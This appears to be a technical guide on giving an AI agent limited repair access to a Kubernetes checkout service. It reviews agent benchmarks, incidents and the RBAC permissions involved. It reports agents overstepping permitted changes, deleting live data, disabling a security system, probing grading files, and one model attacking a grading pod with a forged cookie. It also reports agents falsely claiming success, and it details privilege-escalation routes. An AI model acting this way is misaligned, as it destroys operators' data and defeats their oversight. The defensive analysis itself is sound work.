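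Two cases involved a fault the retailer should expect, a release with a wrong image tag. In Online Boutique's checkout service, an agent called Keep-agent rolled back the release three minutes after the fault appeared, and the service recovered. In another shop, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the test's safety rules rejected. When it chose a rollback, the fault had two minutes left, which was too short for the repair to take effect. The checkout agent could not have tried those configuration changes, so a short list of permitted actions might have saved time as well as reducing risk.

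Tian and colleagues also measured intervention risk, the share of an agent's actions that broke a safety rule or targeted services the reported incident could not affect. The rate ranged from zero for several methods to 34.9% for a simple agent with GPT-5.6 Luna. With Kimi K2.5, the same agent's rate was 21.7% in the main test and 59.3% with a different schedule of faults, so a single run can be misleading about an agent's safety. In the main test, no agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the namespace or reading a Secret, so the rates there come entirely from actions on the wrong services.

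An agent can have a low risk score even if many of its actions aren't useful. Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 scored 1.4%, but 46% of its actions touched a service with no active fault. An action doesn't raise the score if it's on a service that the incident could affect, even a healthy one.

With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine language-model methods left users with more failed or slow requests than a run without any agent, and the largest increase was 50%. Part of this is probably variation between runs. One of the five made only five changes in three runs, yet its users had 24% more failed or slow requests. Another agent changed nothing, and its users had 7% fewer. The results do not prove that the agents caused the increase, but they give operators no reason to assume that an active agent is better than none.

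The researchers chose two cheaper models instead of the strongest available because operations teams process so many alerts. The checkout agent has an easier job in one respect, because it can start from the failed release. But a cluster-wide problem could make several releases fail together, and the agents started for each release might then all try to repair it.

### Repairs that restore service but fail a safety check

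*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and checked more than whether service returned. Its 20 tasks use three applications on temporary Kubernetes clusters: two open-source business programs and a purpose-built chat system. Each task has one or more faults, such as a pool of database connections that is too small. The agent works for up to an hour from a pod with limited permissions. Ten models attempted each task three times at every available level of reasoning effort, for 3,000 trials in total.

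A repair had to pass two gates:

1. The outcome gate measured successful requests, delays and errors for three minutes after the agent finished, while new traffic continued.
2. The safety gate tested whether the repair lasted, by restarting the affected service or triggering the fault again. It also checked that the agent had stayed within the permitted changes and left protected data and safeguards intact.

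The researchers confirmed for every task that a correct repair passed both gates and that doing nothing failed. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at one of its higher effort settings, passed about 64% of trials. Averaged over all effort settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 54.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 44.0%. Because there were only 20 tasks, these averages are uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. GPT-6 Astra had a 41% chance of passing a typical task three times in a row.

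Across all models, 71% of trials passed the outcome gate, but only 38% passed both the outcome gate and the safety gate. Of the 2,129 trials that restored service, 990 failed the safety gate, and an operator who checked only the service's health would have accepted them. SREGym's repair rates come from a check much like the outcome gate. Fu and colleagues note that this check doesn't examine unrelated changes or test the repair again later, so SREGym's success rates might fall considerably under a stricter test.

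In 448 failed trials, about 15% of all trials, the agent changed a setting outside the permitted list. More than half of these changes affected a different subsystem from the one with the fault. Others altered a neighbouring setting, took the right setting past its limit or changed protected database settings. The rate was roughly 4% of trials for GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Opus 5.5 and 14% for Fable 5.1, based on the paper's breakdown by model. These figures are the closest available measure of how often recent models overstep their limits on Kubernetes. But the checks were hidden from the agents, so some may have crossed limits they did not know about. The paper's failure totals also differ slightly, at 1,948 in one section and 1,861 in another.

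In 782 failures, the agent's change did not survive a restart or a recurrence of the fault. Such a repair looks complete until, for example, a node fails and the pods restart with the old setting. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 12 tasks that ran in containers and on virtual and physical machines, without managed Kubernetes. Across 18 combinations of agent and model, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, but only 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair lasted. They passed 38.9% of the checks for leftovers, such as an incident still marked as open, although all of these checks came from two tasks.

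The agents in InfraBench had root access to the machines. A language model reviewed 16,511 of their commands and flagged 27, or 0.16%. Of these, 22 probed the test's grading files, and the other five deleted live data, wiped a machine to make it rejoin its group, or switched off a security system across seven machines to get past one faulty rule. The review was incomplete, so the true number may be higher. The rate is also low partly because it is counted per command, and one task can involve dozens of commands. While diagnosing problems, agents in 13 of the 18 combinations opened a database before saving its log of recent changes, which can destroy the evidence needed to recover it.

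An impossible task can lead to more extreme behaviour. An early version of Incident-Arena accidentally left out part of the criteria for submitting a result. Claude Opus 5 then attacked the pod that graded the task, forging a cookie and sending data that made the pod run the agent's code. This is another reason to let the checkout agent stop and report when neither of its two changes fits. It is unclear how common attempts to cheat were in the final trials, because four language models reviewed the same 2,272 trials and the share they flagged ranged from 15% to 68%.

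### Declaring success too early

Agents in Incident-Arena often took the right repair steps and still failed. Fu and colleagues compared each agent's actions with a reference solution. In 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with usable records, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 966 of those trials (59%) passed.

Of the 672 trials that failed, 340 failed only the outcome gate. The repair was correct, but the service had not recovered when the agent declared the work finished. In some trials, a restart was still in progress or a queue was still draining. More often, the fault had left damage that the reference actions alone did not clear, such as duplicate records or a large backlog.

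Another 329 failed a safety check. Many of these agents made the right change and then undid it or went too far. In 145 trials, they moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, they corrected the size of a connection pool and then raised it above its limit.

Agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% of those that took ten minutes or more. Task difficulty does not fully explain the gap, because the faster agents also did better within 11 of the 12 tasks that allowed a comparison. Agents that kept working often kept making changes. They passed 70% of trials when they changed nothing after the full repair, and 53% when they made further changes. Some probably continued because they could see that something was still wrong, so these figures do not prove that stopping sooner would have helped. They do suggest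 that an agent should stop making changes after a repair and watch the service under normal traffic.

Partial repairs were another common cause of false success. On tasks with several faults, 595 trials ended with only part of the reference repair in place. The agent declared the work complete in 549 of them, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

The researchers also built a version of one task that no agent could solve. A hidden program restored the fault about once a second, and the agent had to report whether it had fixed the problem. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent wrongly reported success after a single test write happened to succeed before the fault returned.

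More reasoning improved the pass rate only slightly. Across eight models with the same five effort settings, it rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. The average cost rose 2.3 times.

These results are a reason not to let the agent judge whether its own fix to checkout worked. After a restart or rollback, the pipeline can wait for the rollout to finish and then measure failed orders for several minutes. If the failure rate stays high, the job should report failure even if the agent reports success.

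### How small error rates add up

If each change an agent makes has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an agent that makes 20 changes a day has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of making at least one error on a given day. Over five days, the chance rises to about 63%.

The retailer's agent would act less often, making 104 changes a year if checkout has two failed releases a week and the agent makes one change after each. At the same 1% error rate, the chance of at least one wrong change that year is about 65%. To keep the daily chance of a wrong change below 1%, an operator whose agent makes 20 changes a day would need an error rate of about 1 in 2,000.

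The 1% is only an example, and some measured rates are higher. GPT-6 Astra changed something off the permitted list in roughly 4% of its trials in Incident-Arena. At that rate, 20 tasks in a day would give a 56% chance of at least one such change. This assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely in practice. A misleading log message can cause the same mistake every time the job runs, so errors would occur on fewer days, with several on each.

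These calculations treat all errors alike, although restarting checkout unnecessarily may only slow a few requests, while deleting a volume may lose the business's orders. The useful rate is therefore the rate of errors the operator could not easily reverse. None of the benchmarks measures it directly, and the incidents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club show only that such errors happen.

These benchmarks offer few comparisons between agents and people. Fu and colleagues cite one from DBA-Bench, a test on live PostgreSQL databases, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. The test didn't involve Kubernetes, but it suggests that an experienced engineer is still a much safer choice than an agent for an unfamiliar fault.

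An operator can estimate its own agent's error rate by deliberately breaking a copy of the service many times and recording every change the agent makes. If the agent makes no mistakes in about 300 independent runs, the operator can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000 runs without a mistake.

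## Choosing how the agent's changes reach the cluster

Suppose the checkout agent traces a failed release to a faulty image and decides on a rollback. There are three common ways to carry it out:

- The agent runs kubectl with its own credential.
- The agent calls a tool server, which holds the credential and performs the rollback.
- The agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to a Git repository, that restores the previous image version. After someone merges it, a GitOps controller applies it to the cluster.

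GitOps means keeping the desired state of a cluster in a Git repository, in files called manifests that describe the cluster's objects. A controller, usually Argo CD or Flux, reads the manifests and changes the cluster to match.

| | kubectl | Tool server | Pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of the cluster credential | The agent's job | The tool server | The GitOps controller |
| Where a person can intervene | Nowhere, in an unattended pipeline | Before the call, if the server waits for approval | Before the merge |
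| Time until the change reaches the API server | Seconds | Seconds, plus any wait for approval | Review time, plus up to about three minutes |
| Record | Job log, and the API server's audit log if it is on | The same, plus the server's log of each call | Commit with the exact change, the reason and the name of whoever merged it |
| How to reverse the rollback | Another kubectl command | Another call, if the server offers one | Revert the commit |

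### kubectl with the agent's own credential

The command `kubectl rollout undo deployment/checkout --namespace shop` needs no extra software and works on any cluster. But it requires permission to patch the Deployment, which RBAC cannot limit to rollbacks. This route suits test clusters that the operator can easily rebuild.

If a GitOps controller manages checkout, the rollback may not last, because the repository still names the faulty version. Argo CD's self-heal setting, which is off by default according to its *Automated Sync Policy*, reapplies the repository's version after five seconds. Without self-heal, the rollback lasts until a new commit makes Argo CD apply the manifests again. Flux undoes kubectl edits at its next scheduled check, and the production example in Flux's *Kustomization* schedules one every hour. With that schedule, checkout could recover, pass the pipeline's health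 check and fail again up to an hour later.

Restarts can run into the same problem. If Flux removes the `restartedAt` field, the pods restart a second time.

To make a rollback last, someone has to pause the controller first and commit the previous version to Git before resuming it. Argo CD's rollback function doesn't run while automated sync is on. Flux can pause its work on a single live object if someone adds an annotation, a short note in the object's metadata. An agent allowed to patch checkout can add this annotation too, so an operator shouldn't count on Flux to undo the agent's mistakes.

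### A tool server that holds the credential

With a tool server, the agent calls an operation such as "roll back checkout". The server checks the request, looks up the previous version and sends the patch under its own service account. This is about as fast as kubectl, but the agent can't choose another image or Deployment unless the server accepts one as an argument.

The agent must also be unable to read the server's credential. If the hosted pipeline starts the server inside the agent's job, an agent with a shell may find the credential in a file or an environment variable. The retailer should run the server elsewhere, for example in the cluster. Podala Narasimha goes further and blocks the agent's network route to the API server, so every change must pass through a tool server.

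Podala Narasimha's gateway, which holds calls for approval, applies different rules to each environment. Most changes run automatically in development, trigger a notification in staging and need approval in production. Deletions need approval even in development, and the API server rejects them in production. The approving engineer sees the agent's reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change, and the approval expires after a time.

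If nobody is on call, the retailer has to either let the rollback run without approval or leave checkout down until morning. Letting it run is reasonable if the new version has not changed the database, because the previous version has worked in production and an engineer can undo the rollback later.

An admission policy written for the agent's account won't apply when the agent acts through a tool server, because the request comes from the tool server's account. Podala Narasimha's sample policy covers only accounts in a namespace called `agents`, but the tool servers in the same paper run in a different namespace. An operator who copies the policy needs to extend it to the tool servers' accounts. The API server's audit log will also show the tool server's account instead of the agent's, so the tool server should log which agent and pipeline job made each call.

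A tool server that patches the live Deployment on a GitOps cluster has the same problem as kubectl. It could instead commit the previous image version to Git. If that is the only kind of commit the server can make, the rollback can skip review and will still last.

### A pull request that a controller applies

A rollback of checkout by pull request has four steps:

1. The agent finds the previous image version in the Git history. It opens a pull request that changes one line and quotes the relevant error messages.
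2. An engineer reads the request and merges it.
3. The controller notices the new commit. By default, Argo CD checks Git every two to three minutes, or sooner if the Git host notifies it. Flux's production example checks every minute.
4. The controller patches the Deployment, and Kubernetes replaces the pods as usual.

The agent needs a credential for the repository, but none that can change the cluster. The repository's settings must stop the agent from pushing to the branch that the controller follows and from approving its own pull requests.

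The Git history records who changed what and why, but not always when the change reached the cluster. Argo CD's *Security* gives the example of one person committing several changes and another applying them some time later.

HelixML adopted this route after its agent deleted the company's CI system. The company sells Helix Org, the product that ran the new agent, and its founder's post is the only account of the result. HelixML describes the agent's first repair, in early June 2026:

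1. At 4 a.m., an alert warned that the storage volume of Drone, the company's CI program, had 8.5% of its space left and would probably fill up within four days.
2. The alert started an agent that could read the infrastructure repository and open pull requests but could not run commands on the cluster. The agent found the volume's size, 8Gi (about 8.6 gigabytes), in the settings that Flux used to install Drone.
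3. It read the documentation of Longhorn, the cluster's storage system, to confirm that the volume could grow without downtime. It then opened a pull request that changed 8Gi to 20Gi.
4. In the description, it warned that an upgrade might not change the size, because some Helm charts (installation packages for Kubernetes) treat a volume's settings as fixed. It included a kubectl command for an engineer to use in that case.
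5. The founder merged the request. Flux applied it, and Longhorn enlarged the volume while Drone kept running. The volume went from 91.5% full to 37%.

The founder writes that nobody touched the cluster, but the check afterwards used `kubectl exec`, which runs a command inside a container. Someone therefore still had a powerful credential, and the agent could not confirm its own repair. HelixML plans to have the agent confirm its repairs in the future, which will require at least some access to live data.

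Reverting the commit would have changed the number in the repository and left the volume at 20Gi, because Kubernetes can enlarge a volume claim but not shrink it. This change therefore isn't revertable, although the founder also describes changes made through Git that way.

The repair was an easy test, since it took one line and the agent had four days to get it merged. One success reported by the product's seller is weak evidence of how often such an agent would propose the right change.

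### When a pull request is too slow or cannot help

The founder says that reviewing a one-line change takes ten seconds, but the change still has to wait until a reviewer is awake. In the post, the founder merges the 4 a.m. request at nine. The five-hour delay didn't affect the volume, but the retailer would lose a night's orders if checkout were down for that long. HelixML acknowledges that there is probably no time for review when a volume will fill in 20 minutes, and that even a four-day warning doesn't help if nobody reads the request.

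The fix for many failed releases can wait, however. If the new image won't start but the old pods are still serving customers, a pull request that an engineer merges in the morning is good enough.

Another objection is that a repository shows what should be running but not what has gone wrong. If checkout's pods are stuck after a database outage, the manifests are correct and the evidence of the problem is in the logs. For this reason, HelixML considers pull requests less useful for unfamiliar faults. However, the agent can have separate read-only access to logs and metrics and still propose its changes through Git. HelixML suggests this for adjusting processor limits, where the agent would read recent usage from a read-only dashboard.

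Read access doesn't help an agent that needs to try several repairs, as some did in SREGym, because each attempt requires another merge. Reviewers would soon tire of these merge requests, though they might also stop the agent after the first bad one. Restarts are awkward too, since the agent has to trigger them by committing a meaningless change to the pod template.

Finally, some clusters, including the retailer's, have no GitOps controller. The retailer's release pipeline installs checkout directly, so merging a manifest change would have no effect. The agent could propose reverting the code change behind the release, but the pipeline would then have to build, test and install checkout again. Adopting GitOps just for the agent would mean changing how the retailer makes every release.

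### What a merged change can still do

The controller often has far more power than the agent needs. By default, Flux applies manifests with cluster administrator rights, and Argo CD uses a role with nearly the same rights. A pull request can therefore contain any kind of object, including a rule that gives the agent's own service account full access. Even an agent whose kubectl credential covers only checkout can propose changes to the whole cluster, and a careless merge would apply them.

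Admission policies aimed at the agent don't catch these changes, because the controller sends the request. Podala Narasimha's sample policy rejects deletions by agents with a message to open a pull request instead. Once someone merges the pull request, the controller can carry out the deletion under its own account.

Operators can narrow the controller's rights. Flux can apply each set of manifests under a chosen service account, which an administrator can limit to one namespace. Argo CD needs to read the whole cluster, but administrators can limit its write permissions to selected namespaces and kinds of object. The sample role in Flux's documentation allows every verb on every kind of object in its namespace, so the retailer should write a narrower one for the shop namespace. An automatic check on the repository could also reject any request from the agent that changes more than checkout's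 image version.

Deletion needs particular care because, if pruning is on, the controller deletes live objects when their manifests are removed from the repository. Argo CD leaves pruning off by default. Flux requires operators to turn it on or off explicitly, and its production example turns it on. In Flux, an object called a Kustomization specifies which folder of manifests to apply. By default, if pruning is on, deleting the Kustomization also deletes everything Flux applied from that folder.

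Blended Labs' *How I took down prod* describes an agent that set off such a chain of deletions on June 29, 2026. While investigating a service that kept failing to deploy, the agent found two configuration blocks with the same name and assumed one was a duplicate. It announced that it would remove the block and pushed the commit before the engineer could stop it. The block was the root configuration, which specified what else Flux should install. Flux pruned it, and production went down. The post describes the other services as deleted in one place and frozen in another, so it is unclear how many stopped.

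Git made the cause easy to find, and recovery took about 11 minutes. But reverting the commit was not enough. The configuration that pointed Flux to the repository was gone, so the engineer had to apply it to the cluster by hand. A company that makes all its changes through Git therefore still needs an emergency credential, which the agent should not be able to reach.

Blended Labs' agent could push directly to the branch that Flux followed, so nobody had to approve the commit. Approval doesn't always prevent such a deletion. *Deleting Production in a Few Easy Steps (and How to Fix It)* describes an incident at the database company InfluxData that didn't involve AI. Engineers reviewed and merged a pull request in which an automation error had given new objects the name of an existing application. The reviewers overlooked the difference between names like "app01" and "app02". Argo CD replaced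 the existing application, which ran the company's main service, and deleted a whole production environment.

The engineers started to revert the change but stopped, because Argo CD would have created a new, empty instance. The customers' data had survived on volumes that the company had configured to outlast their Kubernetes objects. Restoring the service took just under six hours.

The faulty request had looked like an addition because InfluxData kept many objects in one file. The company now puts each object in its own file so reviewers can see when a change overwrites something. Reviewers also need to see the final manifests, because a one-line change does not show the objects that tools such as Helm can pull in from other repositories.

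Both controllers can protect individual objects from pruning. Argo CD's *Sync Options* describes `Prune=false`, which blocks pruning, and `Prune=confirm`, which makes Argo CD wait for a person to confirm. Flux has an annotation that blocks pruning, and its documentation recommends using it for namespaces and storage. The retailer should protect the shop namespace and every volume claim in it, and treat any request to remove that protection as a request to delete the object.

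By default, Argo CD also won't automatically prune an application that has no objects left in Git. This check addresses failures like one at Skyscanner in 2021. According to iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay*, a template that had lost a few characters produced no usable configuration, so Argo CD deleted 478 services. But the check would not stop a commit that removed checkout and left other objects in the same application.

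Automatic merging also removes the reviewer. HelixML plans to introduce it for requests that change only a volume's size, once the agent has handled 50 of them correctly. Under such a narrow rule the agent still couldn't delete anything, as the founder argues, but it could again change production without a person's approval. If the rule checks only which setting changes, the agent could also enlarge a volume to any size. Fifty correct changes are weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that gets almost 6% of changes wrong would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 50 in a row right.

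A broader rule could make deletion possible again, since removing a file can remove a live object. According to a chat message at Ory, a company that makes login software, an outage occurred after CI automation removed three files from the repository and the GitOps system then deleted the pods. The remedies it listed as most likely were locks and better human review.

### Choosing a route for each fault

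The retailer can combine the routes. A tool server can offer the two urgent changes, restarting checkout and rolling it back, while the agent proposes everything else for an engineer to review. If the retailer later adopts GitOps, the server should make its rollbacks in Git.

| Situation | Urgency | Reversible? | Live data needed? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version of checkout fails and customers can't order | Minutes | Yes, unless the new version changed the database | Yes | Tool server rolls back without waiting for approval |
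| Pods are stuck after a database outage | Minutes | A restart rarely needs reversing | Yes | Tool server restarts checkout once |
| New version won't start, but old pods still serve customers | Hours | Yes | Some | Pull request on a GitOps cluster; otherwise a tool server with approval |
| Volume will fill up in four days | Days | No, it can't shrink again | The alert is enough | Pull request |
| Volume will fill up in 20 minutes | Minutes | No | Yes | Tool server, after an on-call engineer approves the exact size |
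| Cause is unclear | Any | Unknown | Yes | Read-only access and a written report |
| Repair would delete a Deployment, volume claim or namespace | Any | Often not | Yes | Pull request, with a second confirmation before pruning |
| Trial repair on a disposable test cluster | Any | Operator can rebuild the cluster | Yes | kubectl with a credential for that cluster only |

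## Which operations only read, which change, and which cannot be undone

One easy way to sort an agent's operations is by RBAC verb. `get`, `list` and `watch` read objects, `create`, `update` and `patch` create or change them, and `delete` removes them. An operator could allow reads, restrict changes and forbid deletions.

The verb in a Kubernetes request doesn't reliably indicate how much damage the request can do. Deleting one of checkout's four pods does little harm because the controller creates another, but deleting the claim on a database volume can destroy years of orders. A patch can restart checkout or make it run a different program. Some reads reveal passwords, and two permissions that look read-only have allowed their holders to run commands inside containers.

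### Reads that reveal credentials and customer data

A role that withholds only `get` on Secrets does not protect them, because `list` and `watch` also reveal their contents, as Kubernetes warns. The tool server kubectl-mcp-server comes with a "reader" role that allows all three verbs on Secrets. An agent with that role could collect database passwords and cloud keys, which work outside the cluster, where RBAC has no effect. It might also find the token of a service account that can make changes.

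Kubernetes' built-in `view` role excludes Secrets for this reason, but it covers pods, Deployments, container logs and ConfigMaps, which hold ordinary settings. According to the Kubernetes documentation, ConfigMaps provide no secrecy or encryption. Developers put passwords in them anyway, or write them directly into a pod template, where anyone who can read the Deployment can see them. A crashing program may also print its whole configuration to its log.

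Checkout's logs may also contain customers' names and addresses. AWS Labs' *EKS MCP Server*, a tool server for Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, treats logs and events as sensitive. It has one setting that allows changes and another that allows access to this data. The retailer's agent would need the second, because it can't diagnose a failed release without logs.

If an outside company runs the model, whatever the agent reads goes to that company. The pipeline may also copy it into a job log that every developer can open. The retailer can replace an exposed password but can't take back a customer's address, so it should keep both out of checkout's logs.

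### How "get" on pods/exec allowed commands

RBAC controls `kubectl exec` through `pods/exec`, a subresource (a part of an object with its own permission). Running a command inside a container should require the `create` verb, but for several releases `get` was enough.

The API server chooses which verb to check from the type of HTTP request, treating POST as `create` and GET as `get`. To run a command, kubectl opens a two-way connection. The protocol it originally used began with a POST request, but its replacement, WebSocket, must begin with GET. The API server therefore checked only for `get` permission before the connection carried the command.

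The security blogger raesene tried the same role in two releases. Version 1.29 refused the command, and version 1.31 ran it. Kubernetes' *KEP-4006*, the design document for the switch, gives this sequence:

- **Version 1.30:** kubectl began using WebSocket by default for `exec`, `attach` and `cp`, which copies files to and from containers. Port forwarding, which opens a network connection to a pod, followed in 1.31.
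- **Version 1.35:** The API server began checking for `create` as well, on `pods/exec`, `pods/attach` and `pods/portforward`. Administrators can still turn this check off.
- **Version 1.38:** The plan is to make the check permanent.

The gap is older than 1.30, because the API server already accepted WebSocket connections from other programs. Operators of clusters older than 1.35, released on December 17, 2025 (Kubernetes, 2025), should treat `get` on `pods/exec` as permission to run commands. A role that allows `get` on every resource through the wildcard `*` includes this permission, since the wildcard also covers subresources.

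### Why "get" on nodes/proxy still does

Each node runs a kubelet, a program that starts the node's containers and reports on them. Monitoring programs often query the kubelet's API for metrics or a list of pods. The permission `nodes/proxy` covers that whole API, including the part that runs commands.

The kubelet also determines the verb from the HTTP request, so a WebSocket connection needs only `get`. Since Kubernetes 1.35, the API server has made a second check for `create`, but the kubelet does not. Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* states that `get` on `nodes/proxy` "is not a read-only permission" and lets its holder run commands in any container on the node. Commands sent directly to the kubelet also bypass admission policies, and the API server's audit log does not record their content.

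Security researcher Helton reported this to Kubernetes on November 1, 2025, and published it on January 26, 2026. A search found 69 Helm charts that mention the permission, including charts for widely used monitoring programs, though some use it only with certain options. The method requires network access to the kubelet. A hosted pipeline usually lacks that access, but a tool server inside the cluster may have it.

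The Kubernetes project declined to change the check and called the behaviour intended. Its security team agreed that `nodes/proxy` is risky but argued that a second check would need changes in both the kubelet and the API server and would be "brittle, architecturally incorrect, and potentially incomplete". It preferred to give monitoring programs narrower permissions so that they no longer need `nodes/proxy`.

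Helton objects that Kubernetes had just fixed the same problem in `pods/exec` by adding a second check. This is a good argument that such a check is feasible, although the `pods/exec` fix changed only the API server. Helton also argues that the API server refuses a command that the kubelet accepts. This argument is weaker because the test used a POST request for the API server and a WebSocket connection for the kubelet. In another of Helton's tests, the kubelet also refused a POST request, so the type of request explains the difference.

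The narrower permissions became permanent in Kubernetes 1.36, in April 2026, after being on by default since 1.33. A monitoring program can now list a node's pods with `nodes/pods`, check the kubelet's health with `nodes/healthz` and read its configuration with `nodes/configz`. Kubernetes illustrates the change with a program that needs only `nodes/metrics` and `nodes/stats`, but the design document, *KEP-2862* (2024), lists those two among the permissions that already existed, so such a program could have given up the broader `nodes/proxy` permission earlier.

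After an upgrade to 1.36, existing roles with `nodes/proxy` still allow running commands, because the kubelet checks for `nodes/proxy` when a program lacks the narrow permission. No narrower permission exists for running commands. The designers saw no benefit in separating `exec`, `run` and `attach`, because someone with one of them gains little from the others. To remove this access, operators have to find the roles that include `nodes/proxy`, directly or through a wildcard, and replace that permission.

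Administrators should also check how each kubelet authorizes requests. RBAC limits requests to the kubelet only if the kubelet delegates authorization to the API server. Kubernetes documents `AlwaysAllow` as the default mode, which accepts every authenticated request, as well as requests without credentials unless an administrator disables anonymous access. Many installation tools set a safer mode.

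The checkout agent needs neither permission. It can read pods, events and container logs through the API server using permissions limited to the shop namespace.

### What permission to patch a Deployment allows

Both of the checkout agent's repairs require `patch` on the checkout Deployment. That permission also lets the agent change:

- the image or the command, so the pods run a different program
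- the environment and volumes, which can give that program any Secret, ConfigMap or volume claim in shop
- the service account, so the pods act with the permissions of any account in shop
- the security settings, which can give a container access to the node itself unless the cluster enforces limits on pods
- the number of copies, including zero

An agent that can patch a Deployment can read Secrets even if it is denied `get` on them. It could make a new pod print a Secret to the pod's log, then read the log.

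An agent could do this even if no attacker controls it. The fault in one SREGym problem was a wrong database password, and printing the password is an obvious way to check it.

An agent can restart checkout with `delete` on pods, a narrower permission than `patch` on a Deployment. It deletes the pods one at a time, and the controller replaces them from the unchanged template. This permission doesn't let the agent change the image or mount a Secret. But the agent could delete all four pods at once and interrupt service, which the Deployment's own restart avoids. It could also delete other services' pods in shop, because pod names change too often for a role to list them.

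Changing the number of copies also has its own permission, `patch` on `deployments/scale`. A rollback has no separate permission, so it still requires `patch` on the Deployment.

### Changes that give an agent more power

Several other permissions let an agent gain access that its role doesn't list. Kubernetes warns about these in particular:

- **Creating pods** gives much the same access as patching a Deployment.
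- **Creating persistent volumes** can expose a node's own files, because a volume can point to a folder on the node.
- **Issuing tokens**, through `create` on `serviceaccounts/token`, lets an agent act as an existing service account.
- **Impersonation**, through the verb `impersonate`, lets it send requests as another user.
- **Editing roles** is normally safe, because Kubernetes stops users from granting rights they don't have. The verbs `escalate` and `bind` remove that protection.
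- **Requesting and approving client certificates** lets an agent create a login under any name, including that of a Kubernetes system component.
- **Changing admission webhooks**, which are outside programs that check or alter writes, lets it read objects as they enter the cluster and sometimes modify them.
- **Patching a namespace** can change the labels that determine which security rules apply to its pods. A role limited to shop can include this permission for shop itself.

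None of these operations deletes anything, so a reviewer or tool that looks only for deletions would let them through. They're also harder to undo than they look. An administrator can remove a bad role in seconds, but an agent may already have used it to copy Secrets or create tokens. A token works until it expires or someone deletes its service account. Kubernetes cannot revoke a client certificate before it expires, although administrators can remove the permissions granted to the name on it.

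The checkout agent needs none of these permissions. If a tool server's installation guide includes granting one of them, the retailer should find out which feature uses it and turn that feature off if possible.

### Changes that an engineer can reverse

There is nothing to reverse after a restart, but Checkout loses anything its pods held only in memory. The old containers' logs may also disappear, so the agent should save them first. The new pods may pick up a setting that someone changed weeks ago, or they may fail because the image is no longer available, which halts the rollout.

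Kubernetes keeps ten old versions of a Deployment's template by default, so an engineer can normally reverse a rollback by restoring the newer version. But if the newer version changed the database's structure, the older one may fail or write bad data, which switching back won't repair.

Before an agent scales checkout to zero, it should record how many copies are running, because an engineer will need that number to bring checkout back. An autoscaler, which normally adjusts the number of copies, won't restore them, because Kubernetes turns autoscaling off for a Deployment that someone has scaled to zero.

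Deleting the Deployment is harder to reverse, because the old versions of its template disappear with it and `kubectl rollout undo` no longer works. The retailer can still recover by running the last good release through its pipeline again, but changes made directly on the cluster are lost unless the release files include them. Any separate volume claim that the pods used remains after the deletion.

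### How one deletion spreads

Many Kubernetes objects record which other object owns them. A Deployment owns its ReplicaSets, which own the pods. By default, when someone deletes an owner, a controller called the garbage collector also deletes the objects that depend on it. The option `--cascade=orphan` leaves them in place.

The garbage collector deletes pods with its own permissions, so an agent that may delete Deployments but not pods can still remove all of checkout's pods by deleting its Deployment. A dry run doesn't show this, because `kubectl delete --dry-run=server` lists only the object in the command and not its dependents.

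Deleting the shop namespace removes everything in it, including Deployments, Secrets, service accounts and volume claims. Nobody can cancel the deletion once it starts. The retailer could reinstall its services from their release files, but it would need other copies of the Secrets and of any data on the volumes. A role that allows every verb on every kind of object in shop includes permission to delete the namespace.

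A custom resource definition (CRD) adds a new kind of object to a cluster. Argo CD and Flux, for example, use CRDs for the objects that specify what to install. Deleting a CRD deletes every object of that kind in all namespaces, even though the command names only the definition. Deleting Flux's Kustomization CRD can also delete the services those Kustomizations installed, if Flux responds by pruning.

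If someone deletes a volume claim and the volume's reclaim policy is `Delete`, recovering the data requires a backup or help from the storage provider. Under `Retain`, the volume and its data survive, but an administrator must reconnect the volume by hand before a new claim can use it.

An administrator can change an existing volume's reclaim policy from Delete to Retain without interrupting the application. The retailer should do this for any volume that stores orders before an agent gets access to the cluster. This makes recovery possible, though InfluxData's experience suggests it may not be quick.

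A patch can also complete a deletion that Kubernetes is blocking. Some objects have finalizers, markers that prevent removal until a controller has finished its cleanup. A persistent volume claim keeps its finalizer while a pod is using it, so a claim awaiting deletion may look stuck to an agent. Deleting the finalizer is a common remedy for stuck objects, but it also removes the protection on a claim that the pod is still using.

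### Read-only switches on tool servers

Many tool servers for Kubernetes have a read-only setting, which limits only what the tool server does for the agent. If the agent finds the tool server's credential in a file and uses it with kubectl, the setting has no effect. A read-only RBAC role would still apply, because the API server checks every request made with that credential.

The servers also have different defaults, and some have confusingly similar names. Red Hat's *Kubernetes MCP server* (2025) describes a server that allows full control of the cluster unless restricted. Kubernetes MCP Server's *Configuration Reference* explains the restrictions. The `read_only` setting limits the agent to tools labelled read-only, so it depends on those labels being correct. The `disable_destructive` setting removes tools labelled destructive, which include tools for updates as well as deletions.

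Another setting, `denied_resources`, blocks chosen kinds of object, such as Secrets. The list is empty by default, so `read_only` alone does not block Secrets. Even when Secrets are blocked, an agent could still make a Deployment mount one if the server allows changes to Deployments.

Projects also differ in which commands they count as reading. An early version of mcp-kubernetes (2025), a Microsoft tool server, classifies `exec` and `cp` as tools that can make changes. AKS-MCP, Microsoft's server for its managed Kubernetes service, has an optional set of older tools that lists both commands as available even in read-only mode. The categories also give little indication of whether a change can be undone. For example, mcp-kubernetes classifies both adding a label to an object and deleting the object as "read-write".

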